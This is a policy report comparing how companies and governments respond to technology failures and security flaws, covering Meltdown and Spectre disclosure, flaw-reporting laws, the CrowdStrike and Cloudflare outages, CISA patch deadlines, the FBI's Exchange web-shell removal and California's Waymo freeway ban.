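Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processors. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions are coming and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work but leaves traces from which a hostile program can infer the contents of memory it isn't allowed to read. Google's researchers told the chipmakers in June 2017. The repairs required changes to operating systems as well as to the chips' internal code, so Microsoft, Apple and the large cloud companies had to take part. Google moved the disclosure deadline to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, according to a letter from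 the chipmaker AMD described in AppleInsider's *Intel failed to disclose Meltdown and Spectre to government*. A news site broke the story on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day.

None of the companies had told CERT/CC or US-CERT, its counterpart in the Department of Homeland Security, about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, SecurityWeek reported. Senator John Thune, whose committee had questioned the companies, said that only IBM reported contacting the US government before 3 January (MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*). Some customers had heard much earlier. The chip designer Arm told some of its customers within ten days of learning about the flaws, and Intel reportedly told a group that included Chinese companies, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Senators worried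 that a foreign government could have learned of the flaws before the US government did.

Intel said it saw no need to tell U.S. authorities about flaws in its chips because hackers had not exploited them, according to Reuters' *Intel delayed in informing U.S. officials about chip flaws until made public* (2018). Under that reasoning, companies would not tell governments about a flaw until an attack had begun, when governments have the least time to prepare.

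Manion thought the process had been "reasonably successful", since rival companies cooperated and protected many users at once. But the early publication surprised the organisations that had to respond, and they spent a great deal of effort working out how the flaws affected them. Intel's patches made computers unstable, a Microsoft update stopped some machines from starting, and an early patch for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion blamed these problems on the difficulty of the technology as well as the lack of notice, so telling more people would have prevented only some of them. The secrecy is known to have caused confusion and wasted work, but no one has traced any break-ins to it.

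The chipmakers had been working on patches since June, while officials were only learning of the problem from the news on 3 January. If response times are counted from 3 January, the chipmakers appear to have had patches almost at once. Companies therefore seem faster than governments partly because coordinated disclosure deliberately gives them a head start.

Companies have respectable reasons for leaving governments out. Each additional person who knows about a flaw makes a leak more likely, although Manion knew of no leaks from Homeland Security's teams and only a few, in 30 years, from organisations that CERT/CC had told in private. Vendors also say they have to be fair. A company with customers in 100 countries cannot easily tell one government and refuse the others, and some of those governments would like to use the flaw. Microsoft has a programme for telling approved governments about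 flaws five days before publication, but it would not have helped here because the news leaked six days early.

### When the law requires an early report

Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies doing business in the country to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes this limit as current law. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, read the rule as also covering flaws in products that a firm uses but other companies make. On that reading, Alibaba told the ministry about Log4Shell more than two weeks late.

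A government that learns of every flaw within two days could, in principle, warn hospitals and power companies long before a patch exists, but it could also use the flaws in attacks. Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry passes the reports to China's national response centre, whose partners with access include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft saw Chinese hackers use more zero-days in the rule's first year and thought that this "likely reflects" the new requirements, as quoted in The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities*. Cary and Del Rosso cautioned that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

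Later evidence shows Chinese demand for such flaws more clearly than it shows that the reporting rules help meet it. Insurance Journal (2025) described chat records in which employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days from a Chinese hacking contest. US prosecutors have charged several of the company's employees with hacking on behalf of Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Its foreign ministry says the reporting rules are meant to prevent leaks.

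The Chinese rules may also slow repairs by forbidding researchers to publish a flaw before a patch exists, unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. A researcher in China therefore cannot credibly threaten a slow vendor with publication, and the ministry would have to apply the pressure instead.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report a flaw within 24 hours if attackers are actively exploiting it. They must follow up with an assessment within 72 hours and a final report, for which the law allows 14 days. The reports go to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to a national response team. In late July, seven weeks before the duty began, ENISA had not opened the reporting platform or offered a public test of it, according to *Policy Pulse*. The Act also requires manufacturers to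 have their own coordinated disclosure policy, with full compliance due in December 2027 (HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*).

The objection to early reporting is weaker here, but it still applies. The Act requires reports only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If it had applied in 2017, it would not have required anyone to report Spectre and Meltdown while nobody was exploiting them. But the vendor may have no patch after 24 hours, and a spy agency that learns of a flaw from the report could use it until a patch arrives. The public benefit depends on whether officials can tell threatened organisations something useful before the patch is ready, such as which machines to disconnect.

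### The public money behind a private system

Vendors and researchers handle most disclosure, but they rely on publicly funded institutions. CERT/CC belongs to a research centre that the US Defense Department sponsors. NIST, a government agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database, which has fallen badly behind. The number of flaws waiting for NIST to add details grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025, according to an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general that *Policy Pulse* summarised. The auditors also found that severity scores from independent evaluators were consistent only 12% of the time.

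A delay in scoring flaws slows repairs even when the vendor has been quick. A hospital with 400 patches to install and two people to do it needs to know which ones are urgent, but the database doesn't provide that information for flaws in its backlog. Vendors and security firms increasingly supply the scores. Vendors know their own products best, but they also have a reason to rate their own flaws leniently.

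### AI and the length of an embargo

AI is adding to the flaws reported through coordinated disclosure. Big Sleep, an AI project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero that looks for software flaws, reports what it finds under the same 90-day rule. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find flaws, has disclosed some in OpenSSL and Linux through the usual channels, and in July 2026 it gained the right to issue CVE numbers for its own products. Sonatype recorded a rise in security advisories, but its count does not separate flaws found by AI from the rest, so AI's share of the rise is not yet known.

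AI can also help attackers turn a published flaw into a working attack. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published results from 41 real-world exploit tasks. Leading models ran their own code on the target in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose makers were about to release its files for download, did so in none. When Project Zero defended publishing unpatched flaws, it assumed that turning a flaw into an attack takes rare skills. That assumption is weaker now, and will weaken further as downloadable models catch up.

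Attackers were already exploiting simple flaws soon after disclosure in 2014, as with Heartbleed. Since 2024, according to Mandiant, attacks have on average begun before the patch was released. AI therefore has more room to speed up attacks on complicated flaws, where defenders used to have weeks to respond.

Faster discovery also makes a long embargo riskier. Suppose that attackers independently find a given secret flaw at a steady rate *r*. The chance that they find it during an embargo of length *T* is

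1 − e^(−*rT*).

If attackers have a 10% chance of finding a flaw within a year, they have about a 2.6% chance of finding it during a 90-day embargo. If AI made them find flaws ten times as quickly, the 90-day chance would rise to about 23%, and the embargo would have to shrink to nine days to bring it back to 2.6%. These rates are invented, and defenders who use AI to find and fix flaws first would lower the risk. But even a vendor whose AI wrote every patch in an hour would find a nine-day limit hard to meet. In Schoen's figures, Chrome, the fastest browser, took more than three weeks to get a finished repair to its users.

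## Why did a 78-minute fix take ten days to work?

Browser makers can take weeks to get a finished fix to their users, but the security company CrowdStrike could update its Falcon software on millions of computers in little more than an hour. Falcon monitors customers' computers for attacks, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it new information about attackers' methods. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it took ten days to get nearly all copies of Falcon running again.

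Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that less than 1% of all Windows computers crashed, but many of these belonged to organisations that run critical services. In Britain the outage took down a computer system used by more than half of general practices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* (2024).

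| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike sends out the faulty file |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 19 July, about 07:00 | A US non-profit emails repair instructions to its customers |
| 19 July, 15:30 | CISA issues its first alert |
| 21 July | CISA points users to a Microsoft repair tool that runs from a USB drive |
| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repairs |
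| 24 July | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online |
| 29 July | About 99% are online |

### How one file crashed the machines

Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on each computer, compares activity on the machine with rules in files that CrowdStrike sends over the internet. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that the company added in February 2024. Rules of this type had 21 fields, each for a piece of information to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 pieces.

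Nobody noticed the missing value for almost five months. In CrowdStrike's tests, and in the first rules it sent to customers, the 21st field accepted any value, so the sensor never had to read one. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that did check the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist, read past the end of its list into other memory, and crashed. The whole computer crashed too, because the sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows. CrowdStrike had an automatic checker to catch bad files before release, but it was built on the wrong assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values.

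### Why so many machines needed repair by hand

Withdrawing the file stopped the harm from spreading. Computers that were switched off during the 78 minutes, or connected to the internet only afterwards, never received it. But the withdrawal could not by itself restart a computer that had already crashed. Many crashed again at each restart because the sensor loads early when Windows starts.

To recover without help, a computer had to download the corrected file before the faulty one crashed it again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart their machines and connect them by cable, which gets a machine online faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to repair each computer separately. Many businesses encrypt their disks, so that person might first have to find the machine's recovery key.

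Repairs took less manual work over the following days. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers, and CrowdStrike found a way to make Falcon treat the faulty file as a known threat, which could automatically repair some machines with good network connections. CrowdStrike did not have this remote repair ready when the machines failed, and switched it on for most customers on 23 July, four days after the crash.

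The recovery percentages make the recovery look more complete than it was. CrowdStrike compared the number of Windows sensors online with the number before the update, so its figures include all the machines that never crashed. If it had 30 million Windows sensors, a 3% shortfall would be 900,000 machines, more than a tenth of the 8.5 million that had crashed. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so by 29 July the company could no longer tell from its count whether missing computers were broken or switched off. Some customers may have needed longer than ten days.

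Some services stayed disrupted after their computers were working again. Most airlines had their systems running within hours and returned to normal in a few days, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United cancelled about 1,500. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta had trouble with the system that assigns crews to flights, and an airline can't reopen a route until it has a crew in the right city. Delta put its losses at more than $500 million. Delta and CrowdStrike have sued each other over who was to blame.

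### What governments did

CISA's first alert came ten hours after CrowdStrike withdrew the file. CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) mainly directed people to CrowdStrike's instructions and warned that criminals were using the outage for phishing. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that serves state and local governments, had emailed repair steps to customers of its security service more than eight hours before CISA's alert, according to its *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*. Canada's cyber agency also issued an alert that day.

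CISA held online meetings with more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies. In *JCDC’s Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), CISA credits its coordination with helping to speed up repairs, but offers no measurement to support this. The meetings may have saved agencies some time finding the right instructions.

An earlier alert would probably have changed little. After Heartbleed, emails from researchers helped operators find vulnerable machines they had missed, but in this outage the blue error screen made affected computers easy to find. Customers didn't have enough people to repair them. A government could have lent technicians to hospitals and emergency services, but only if it already had them on standby that Friday morning.

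Officials also looked into who was responsible for the disruption. By 24 July, Congress had summoned CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, to explain the failure. Within days of the crash, the US Transportation Department opened an inquiry into Delta's treatment of its passengers. According to Shepardson (2026), in *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike*, the department decided in November 2025 to close the inquiry without seeking penalties, and the decision became public the following June. The department found that Delta had given prompt refunds and adequate help with baggage.

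Neither step could have shortened the outage, though penalties might make companies prepare better for the next one. Southwest Airlines had a breakdown in December 2022 that lasted unusually long because of its own crew-scheduling system. It agreed to a $140 million settlement with the department, which waived $11 million of what Southwest owed in December 2025. Delta had seen both the breakdown and the settlement, but it still had scheduling trouble in 2024. Two airlines are too few to show whether fines work, but this example is discouraging.

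### Releasing updates in stages

The best chance to limit the damage came before 04:09. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company sent out rule files without the same staged rollout, because it wanted to respond quickly to new methods of attack. Even customers who had chosen an older sensor version had no similar control over these files.

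CrowdStrike changed how it releases rule files within weeks. A new file now goes to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups. After each step the company waits and checks for problems, and it can withdraw the file before more customers receive it. Customers can also choose when and where they receive these files. The company changed the sensor to check whether a value exists before reading it, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

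Staging helps only if the company waits longer at each stage than it takes to notice a fault. Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours. If it had still noticed the fault and withdrawn the file within 78 minutes, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If it had waited only 30 minutes, the file would have reached larger groups before the company withdrew it.

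The other 99% of machines, however, wait at least two hours for protection. That delay matters little for most updates, but attackers can begin using a newly published flaw within hours, as they did with React2Shell. A security company therefore needs a faster way to release updates in emergencies, and has to accept that these releases are more likely to break something.

CrowdStrike and Microsoft are also trying to reduce the damage a faulty sensor can do. Windows can usually keep running if a program crashes outside the kernel, so Microsoft has been adding ways for security software to do more of its work there. CrowdStrike promised to use them, but said in August 2024 that much work remained before a robust security product could run entirely outside the kernel.

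### Cloudflare's emergency fix

Cloudflare learned the risks of instant updates from its own failures, more than a year after CrowdStrike's. On 5 December 2025, while changing its servers to block attacks through React2Shell, it cut off customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it handles.

Cloudflare was rolling out the protective change gradually. The change let it inspect larger web requests, but an internal testing tool could not handle the new size. Engineers decided to turn the tool off, which seemed harmless because customers' traffic did not depend on it. According to Cloudflare (2025), they did this through a system that changes settings on all its servers within seconds. They used an emergency off-switch that had worked many times before but had never been used on this type of rule. This triggered a mistake that had been in the code for years, and the affected servers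 began returning errors instead of web pages.

Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change. Its staff reversed the change 21 minutes later, and all traffic was flowing again within another minute.

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty change to withdrawal | 78 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Withdrawal to normal or nearly normal service | About ten days | 1 minute |
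| Who owned the broken machines | Customers | Cloudflare |

Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, when an automatic update to its bot-detection system disrupted traffic for more than two hours. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) blames both outages on the company's practice of sending changes in settings everywhere at once, even though it tested new software and released it in stages. CrowdStrike had made the same distinction between software and rule files, and had publicly described the danger 15 months before Cloudflare's November outage. Cloudflare was still working on a remedy on 5 December. In May 2026 it reported that it had finished the work, and that risky changes in settings now go out in stages and are reversed automatically if something goes wrong.

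Companies can therefore fix their own mistakes quickly and still be slow to learn from one another's. One explanation, from Schneier on Security's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, is that the market rewards technology companies for how their products perform when everything works and gives them little reason to plan for failure. If so, a government could do more by requiring staged releases than by sending alerts during an outage. Such a rule would need an exception for emergencies, and officials would have to decide what counts as one.

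The pressure to fix things quickly has grown since. In November 2026, separate failures hit email, banking and air travel in the United States within a week. Officials blamed maintenance and technical changes, not an attack, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Arun Sundararajan of New York University thought companies had become much better at finding problems but not equally fast at fixing them. Vasant Dhar, also of the university, objected that nobody had fully explained the outages. The air-travel failure, at least, began with the replacement of old copper cables, so it is weak evidence about rushed security patches.

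### When a rollback restores service

A rollback (a return to an earlier version) works quickly when the broken system can still receive instructions. Cloudflare's servers could still receive them, but many CrowdStrike customers' computers crashed too soon to do so. A hosted AI model is like Cloudflare's servers in this respect, because the developer or its partner controls the machines.

The company's staff also need access to their own controls. During both of Cloudflare's outages, its security systems kept some employees from the tools they needed, and some internal tools also failed. In November, customers who weren't already logged in could not reach their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was down. Cloudflare has since created backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026.

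Someone must also know what to undo. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare could each look for a change made minutes earlier, but Microsoft had no such obvious cause to look for when its email service and other Microsoft 365 programs failed on 12 November 2026. Microsoft (2026) blamed a hidden defect in Windows that appeared only when planned maintenance and a shift in traffic coincided with the busiest hours of the North American day. Although the failed servers were Microsoft's own, the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026).

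An update introduced the defect in July, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Rolling back to the previous day's software would therefore have left the defect in place, while rolling back to June would have removed four months of other repairs. The older the defect, the more repairs a rollback removes, and if those include security patches, the restored service will have flaws that attackers have had months to study.

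## Why are companies usually quicker, and when have governments been?

When Cloudflare broke its own network in December 2025, its alerts went off within three minutes and its engineers needed nobody's permission to undo the change. Governments rarely have either advantage. Officials often learn of a failure from the company or the news, and they need legal authority before they can intervene in a private system. But a company that can stop harm quickly may not want to. In some cases, a government has stepped in first or made owners finish repairs they had put off.

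### What makes companies fast

A company's main advantage is control. It can change or switch off a service that runs on its own servers with a few commands. A government usually has to persuade or order the company to do so, which adds a step even when the company agrees at once.

Companies also tend to see trouble first, because the evidence appears in their own error logs and customer complaints. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that the deepest knowledge of what AI models can do and where they are weak lies mostly within the companies that develop them.

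The law slows governments down too. Managers can suspend their own product as soon as they decide to, but an agency has to find a law that covers the case, gather evidence that would stand up to a challenge, and sometimes get a judge's approval. These requirements protect people from officials who are mistaken or overreaching.

Finally, large technology companies keep engineers who already know the system on call day and night. No government could employ such specialists for every important product. Log4j's volunteer maintainers had no one paid to be on call at night either, so this advantage belongs to rich companies more than to private organisations in general.

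This explains how fast a company can act once it decides to, but that decision depends on how much the harm will cost the company.

### Why companies hold back

The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages immediately and visibly hurt paying customers, so both companies had strong reason to respond quickly. Much of companies' reputation for speed comes from failures like these. Companies have less reason to hurry when a flaw is hidden, which is why researchers set disclosure deadlines.

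Most of the harm from a hidden software flaw falls on people other than the maker, a cost economists call an externality. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) applies this idea to companies that release software with flaws they know about. Buyers can't see the list of known flaws, so they can't ask for a lower price. Sistany builds on Ross Anderson, a pioneer of security economics, who argued in 2001 that bad incentives cause at least as much computer insecurity as weak technology does.

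Stopping a service also means losing revenue, and customers may leave for rivals that have not stopped. Egan and colleagues expect competition, both among AI companies and between the United States and China, to push developers towards weaker safeguards and less openness. They cite Google, which promised in 2024 to report publicly on what its AI systems could do. After releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google took three weeks to publish a brief description of the model and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. The delay fits their argument, but it is weak evidence of how a company would behave in an emergency.

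Admitting a fault can also be expensive. Sistany points out that if a company has recorded a flaw, rated it and put off the repair, that record is unusually good evidence against it in court. A sudden shutdown could also be used as evidence that the company thought its product was dangerous. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise waiting until the engineers are certain.

A shortage of staff can look like reluctance from the outside. Sistany cites figures from Qualys, the scanning company, on flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The number of cases facing security teams rose by 78% in a year. Teams still closed cases in a median of nine days, but they reached a smaller share of them, and the share of flaws left entirely untouched rose from 12% to 16%. Fining a company whose team is already working at full capacity will help only if the company then hires more people.

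### A shutdown that does not pay

An example with invented figures shows how a company can have good information and a working off-switch and still leave its product running. Suppose a company runs an online service that controls home heating. Its engineers find a fault that will soon start to damage customers' boilers and will take three days to repair. If the service stays on, the damage will come to $20 million, of which the company will have to pay $4 million. If the company switches the service off, it will lose $5 million in profit, and customers will suffer $3 million worth of inconvenience from adjusting their heating by hand.

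| | Cost to the company | Cost to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the service on | $4 million | $16 million | $20 million |
| Switch it off for three days | $5 million | $3 million | $8 million |

The company saves $1 million by leaving the service on, but everyone together ends up $12 million worse off. It would shut the service down only if it had to pay for more than a quarter of the damage.

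Competition makes the problem worse, because customers may leave for rivals during a shutdown. If the shutdown also drove away customers worth $3 million, the company would shut down only if it had to pay for more than 40% of the damage. Society would lose little from this, because the rivals would gain most of what the company lost. An order that made every company with the same fault stop at once would remove the worry about losing customers to rivals.

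If the damage is a risk rather than a certainty, a shutdown is worth its total cost of $8 million whenever the chance of damage is above 40%, because 40% of $20 million is $8 million. The company, however, would leave the service on even if a perfect warning made it sure of the damage a month ahead, so its decision stage would last until somebody changed its incentives.

A government can change how a company responds by making it pay for more of the damage, fining it or ordering it to stop. An order works only if officials know about the fault, whereas a rule on who pays for damage can work without their knowing, because the company will consider it when deciding what to do.

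The example leaves out reputation, which often creates the opposite incentive. A company that hides a fault and gets caught may lose far more than $5 million. That risk is greatest when customers can trace the harm to its source, as they could with CrowdStrike, and much smaller when a break-in could have come through any of a dozen products.

### CISA's deadlines for known flaws

The US government has tried to speed up repairs in its own offices by setting binding deadlines. In November 2021, a few weeks before its order on Log4Shell, CISA issued *BOD 22-01*, which created a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and required federal civilian agencies to fix every one. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, CISA has evidence that attackers have tried to use it, and a remedy exists. A researcher's demonstration is not enough, nor are signs that someone has been scanning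 for the flaw.

Each entry came with a due date, usually between one and three weeks away, although many older flaws got six months. Companies can read the catalogue but don't have to meet its deadlines, so researchers can compare organisations bound by the deadlines with those that only know about them.

Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used 2023 internet scans to compare federal agencies with other organisations for the security company Bitsight. Agencies fixed on average 63% more of the listed flaws by the deadline, a gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations 34.2%. Edwards credits the directives for the difference, but agencies still missed the deadline for almost half of these critical flaws, which were among the most urgent on the list.

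The agencies may have done better for reasons other than the directive. Larger organisations fixed flaws faster in Bitsight's data, and many federal agencies are large, but Edwards does not mention adjusting for size. The scans covered only internet-facing machines and 195 flaws, about a fifth of the catalogue. There are no figures from before the directive, so the agencies may already have been quicker. The comparison also favours the agencies because it uses deadlines that companies were not required to meet. A company that always meets its own 30-day limit can still miss a 21-day deadline.

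In the same data, government as a whole, which includes states and towns, was among the slower sectors. Veracode's *Public Sector State of Software Security 2025 Report* found that public bodies took 315 days to fix half of their software flaws, compared with 252 days for all organisations. Its figures cover flaws in general rather than the urgent ones in CISA's catalogue, so they don't contradict Bitsight's. Federal agencies seem to be faster when they have a deadline and somebody checks that they meet it. They may also have more money than a small town, and no study here separates the two explanations. *To Patch or Not to Patch*, a 2025 review of why organisations delay patches, found little data on what patching mandates achieve.

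The catalogue may also speed up fixes at organisations it doesn't bind. Bitsight found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. Much of that gap probably reflects severity, because CISA's list contains more critical flaws. For medium-severity flaws, listing made almost no difference.

### The 2026 directive

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the fixed due dates with a system that ranks flaws by risk. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) has agencies ask four questions about each flaw:

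- Can the public reach the affected machine?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attack give partial or total control of the machine?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for every numbered flaw, so an agency only has to work out whether its own machine is exposed. The three-day limit applies to the most dangerous combination. For the least dangerous, the agency can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. CISA (2026) also requires agencies in some cases to check whether an intruder got in before the patch was applied, and gives attackers' use of AI as one reason for the new rules.

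Sistany thinks the most important detail is that the clock starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency's own monitoring records it, whichever comes first. Under most other rules, including the EU's reporting duty, the clock starts only after someone outside has noticed an attack or suffered harm. CISA can use an earlier trigger because agencies' systems already send it scan results automatically, and agencies whose systems can't must report by hand every two weeks.

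A government would find it hard to impose the same duty on software makers. If a company had to act on every flaw it recorded, and nobody else could see its records, the easiest way to comply would be to look for fewer flaws. Sistany therefore argues that an independent record has to come first. No software maker currently gives any authority such a record, so officials can't set a three-day limit on flaws that only the maker knows about.

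Because the directive's criteria are public, attackers can work out which repairs agencies are likely to postpone, a weakness Sistany also points out. Agencies may leave a serious design flaw in an internal system unrepaired for a long time because outsiders can't reach the system directly, but an intruder who has already got in somewhere else might be able to.

The new deadlines will affect some companies indirectly. The directive doesn't bind federal contractors, but agencies must review their contracts to ensure that contractors' work lets the agencies comply, as *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains. FedRAMP (2026) gave cloud providers until 7 December 2026 to adopt matching rules. A company that wants to sell to the government therefore has a commercial reason to fix vulnerabilities quickly.

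### When the FBI cleaned private servers

Deadlines work slowly, and only on organisations that are required to meet them. In 2021 the FBI acted directly, deleting attackers' code from private computers whose owners had not removed it.

In January and February 2021, the first groups of attackers broke into organisations' email through zero-days in Microsoft Exchange Server. Microsoft announced the flaws on 2 March, and other groups then rushed to exploit them on unpatched servers. Many attackers left behind a web shell, which is code that lets them control a server remotely. The patch closed the flaws, but a server patched after a break-in could still have a web shell on it.

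According to the FBI (2021), the flaws affected only servers that organisations ran themselves, not the version that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft and other companies could supply patches and detection tools, and the FBI and CISA published joint advice on 10 March, but the owners had to fix the servers themselves. Owners cleaned thousands of computers, but hundreds of web shells were still in place at the end of March, partly because each had its own name and location, which made it harder to find.

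On 13 April, with a court's permission, the FBI copied each web shell as evidence, then sent a command through it that told the server to delete only that web shell. The Justice Department (2021) said that this removed the remaining web shells of one early hacking group. The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malware, so hackers could break into a server again through the same flaw if its owner did nothing.

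The FBI's operation came 42 days after Microsoft's announcement, which is slow for a first response, but the companies had already done what they could. A private firm that sent the same command without the owners' consent would have risked prosecution for hacking. The legal process slowed the FBI down, but it also allowed the FBI to send the command without that consent.

The FBI had changed computers whose owners did not know about the operation in advance, Breaking Defense's *DOJ Reveals Secret FBI Op To Clean Exchange Servers* (2021) reported. It tried to tell them afterwards, by email or through their internet providers. A judge had approved the search and the command was narrow, which limited the danger. Still, a mistake could have broken the email of hundreds of organisations that had never agreed to the risk. The CrowdStrike outage later showed how much damage one faulty remote change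 can do.

The department has since used court orders in a similar way against Cyclops Blink and PlugX. All three operations dealt with what remained after private efforts had stalled. Officials chose which operations to announce, so these three may give too favourable a picture, as may companies' accounts of their own quick fixes.

### California takes Waymo off the freeway

A government can act much faster when a company needs its permission to operate. Since 30 September 2021, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has held a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to offer paid rides in the state (California DMV, 2021).

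In May 2026 several Waymo cars drove into stretches of freeway closed for construction. The company stopped using freeways that month and began to return to them in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In November three of its cars entered another construction closure, on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

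California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places both new incidents in the same week as the order, so the state needed only days to act. It added a restriction to two permits Waymo already held, one for paid rides and one for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

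The permit also shifted the burden of proof to Waymo. Without a permit, officials would normally have to show that a product is dangerous before they could stop its sale. Here the restriction stays until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Under a similar rule in the boiler example, the company that profits from staying on would no longer make that decision.

Within about a week of California's order, Waymo also took its cars off freeways in the rest of the country, where the order had no force. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that three of the five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, are outside California. Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its performance, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It may also have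 wanted to act before other regulators did.

Waymo left the freeways on its own in May, which supports the weak claim that companies usually contain an incident first. But it went back, and the same kind of incident happened again. A company loses money while its service is off, so it has a reason to restart early, although Waymo may well have believed it had solved the problem. In November the state acted first, and Waymo extended the state's decision to the other states.

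The order may or may not have prevented a serious accident. Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. Early action is typically hard to justify afterwards because the harm it was meant to prevent never happens.

California has also prepared for emergencies that unfold faster. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reported that, under rules from 2026, emergency officials can send a driverless-car company an electronic request to have its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes. If its cars stay or enter anyway, the company may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to the Sierra Daily News. The fire chief knows where the fire is and the company controls the cars, so the rules let each do what it can do fastest. This required officials to settle the powers and the technical link in advance.

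### Are companies the natural first responders?

One view is that private firms are best placed to respond first to a technology crisis because they control the systems and have the data and engineers. Log4Shell and the CrowdStrike outage fit this view, at least in the first hours. Its supporters can also argue that a government with a standing power to alter private systems could misuse it, and that rules written for imagined risks could hold back useful products.

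Egan and colleagues describe AI risk as "a public problem in private hands". They accept that companies have most of the technical knowledge, but argue that companies lack the incentives and legal authority to manage dangers to national security. The leading American developers have published voluntary plans for handling dangerous models, but these get more expensive to follow as the dangers become real, because a developer may have to delay a release while its competitors go ahead.

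Companies also lack some knowledge that governments have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has worked since early 2024 with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons to check its models for nuclear risks. Much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous answer about such weapons is secret, so the company's own engineers could miss one.

Companies are also harder to hold accountable. When a company decides whom to warn first or whose service to cut off, the people affected can't vote it out, and they may have no right to see its reasons or to appeal. Courts and legislatures slow officials down partly to provide those protections, and companies are faster in part because they don't have to provide them.

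A company that takes a risk keeps all of the profit but shares the damage to its industry with its rivals. This is another externality, and it weakens the company's incentive to prevent disasters, even though one bad accident can ruin a whole industry. Egan and colleagues recall that the United States approved no new nuclear reactors for more than 30 years after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Early airline leaders seem to have understood the problem. They asked for federal safety rules because official standards would make the public more willing to fly. Binding every airline to the same rules also keeps a careful company from losing business to a careless one.

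The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the first is mostly about who is able to act and the second is mostly about who has the reason and the right to. The first is strongest when a company controls the system and the failure hurts its own customers, while the second matters most when the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. Both can apply at once, since a company may be the only party able to stop a danger and also the one with the most to lose by stopping it.

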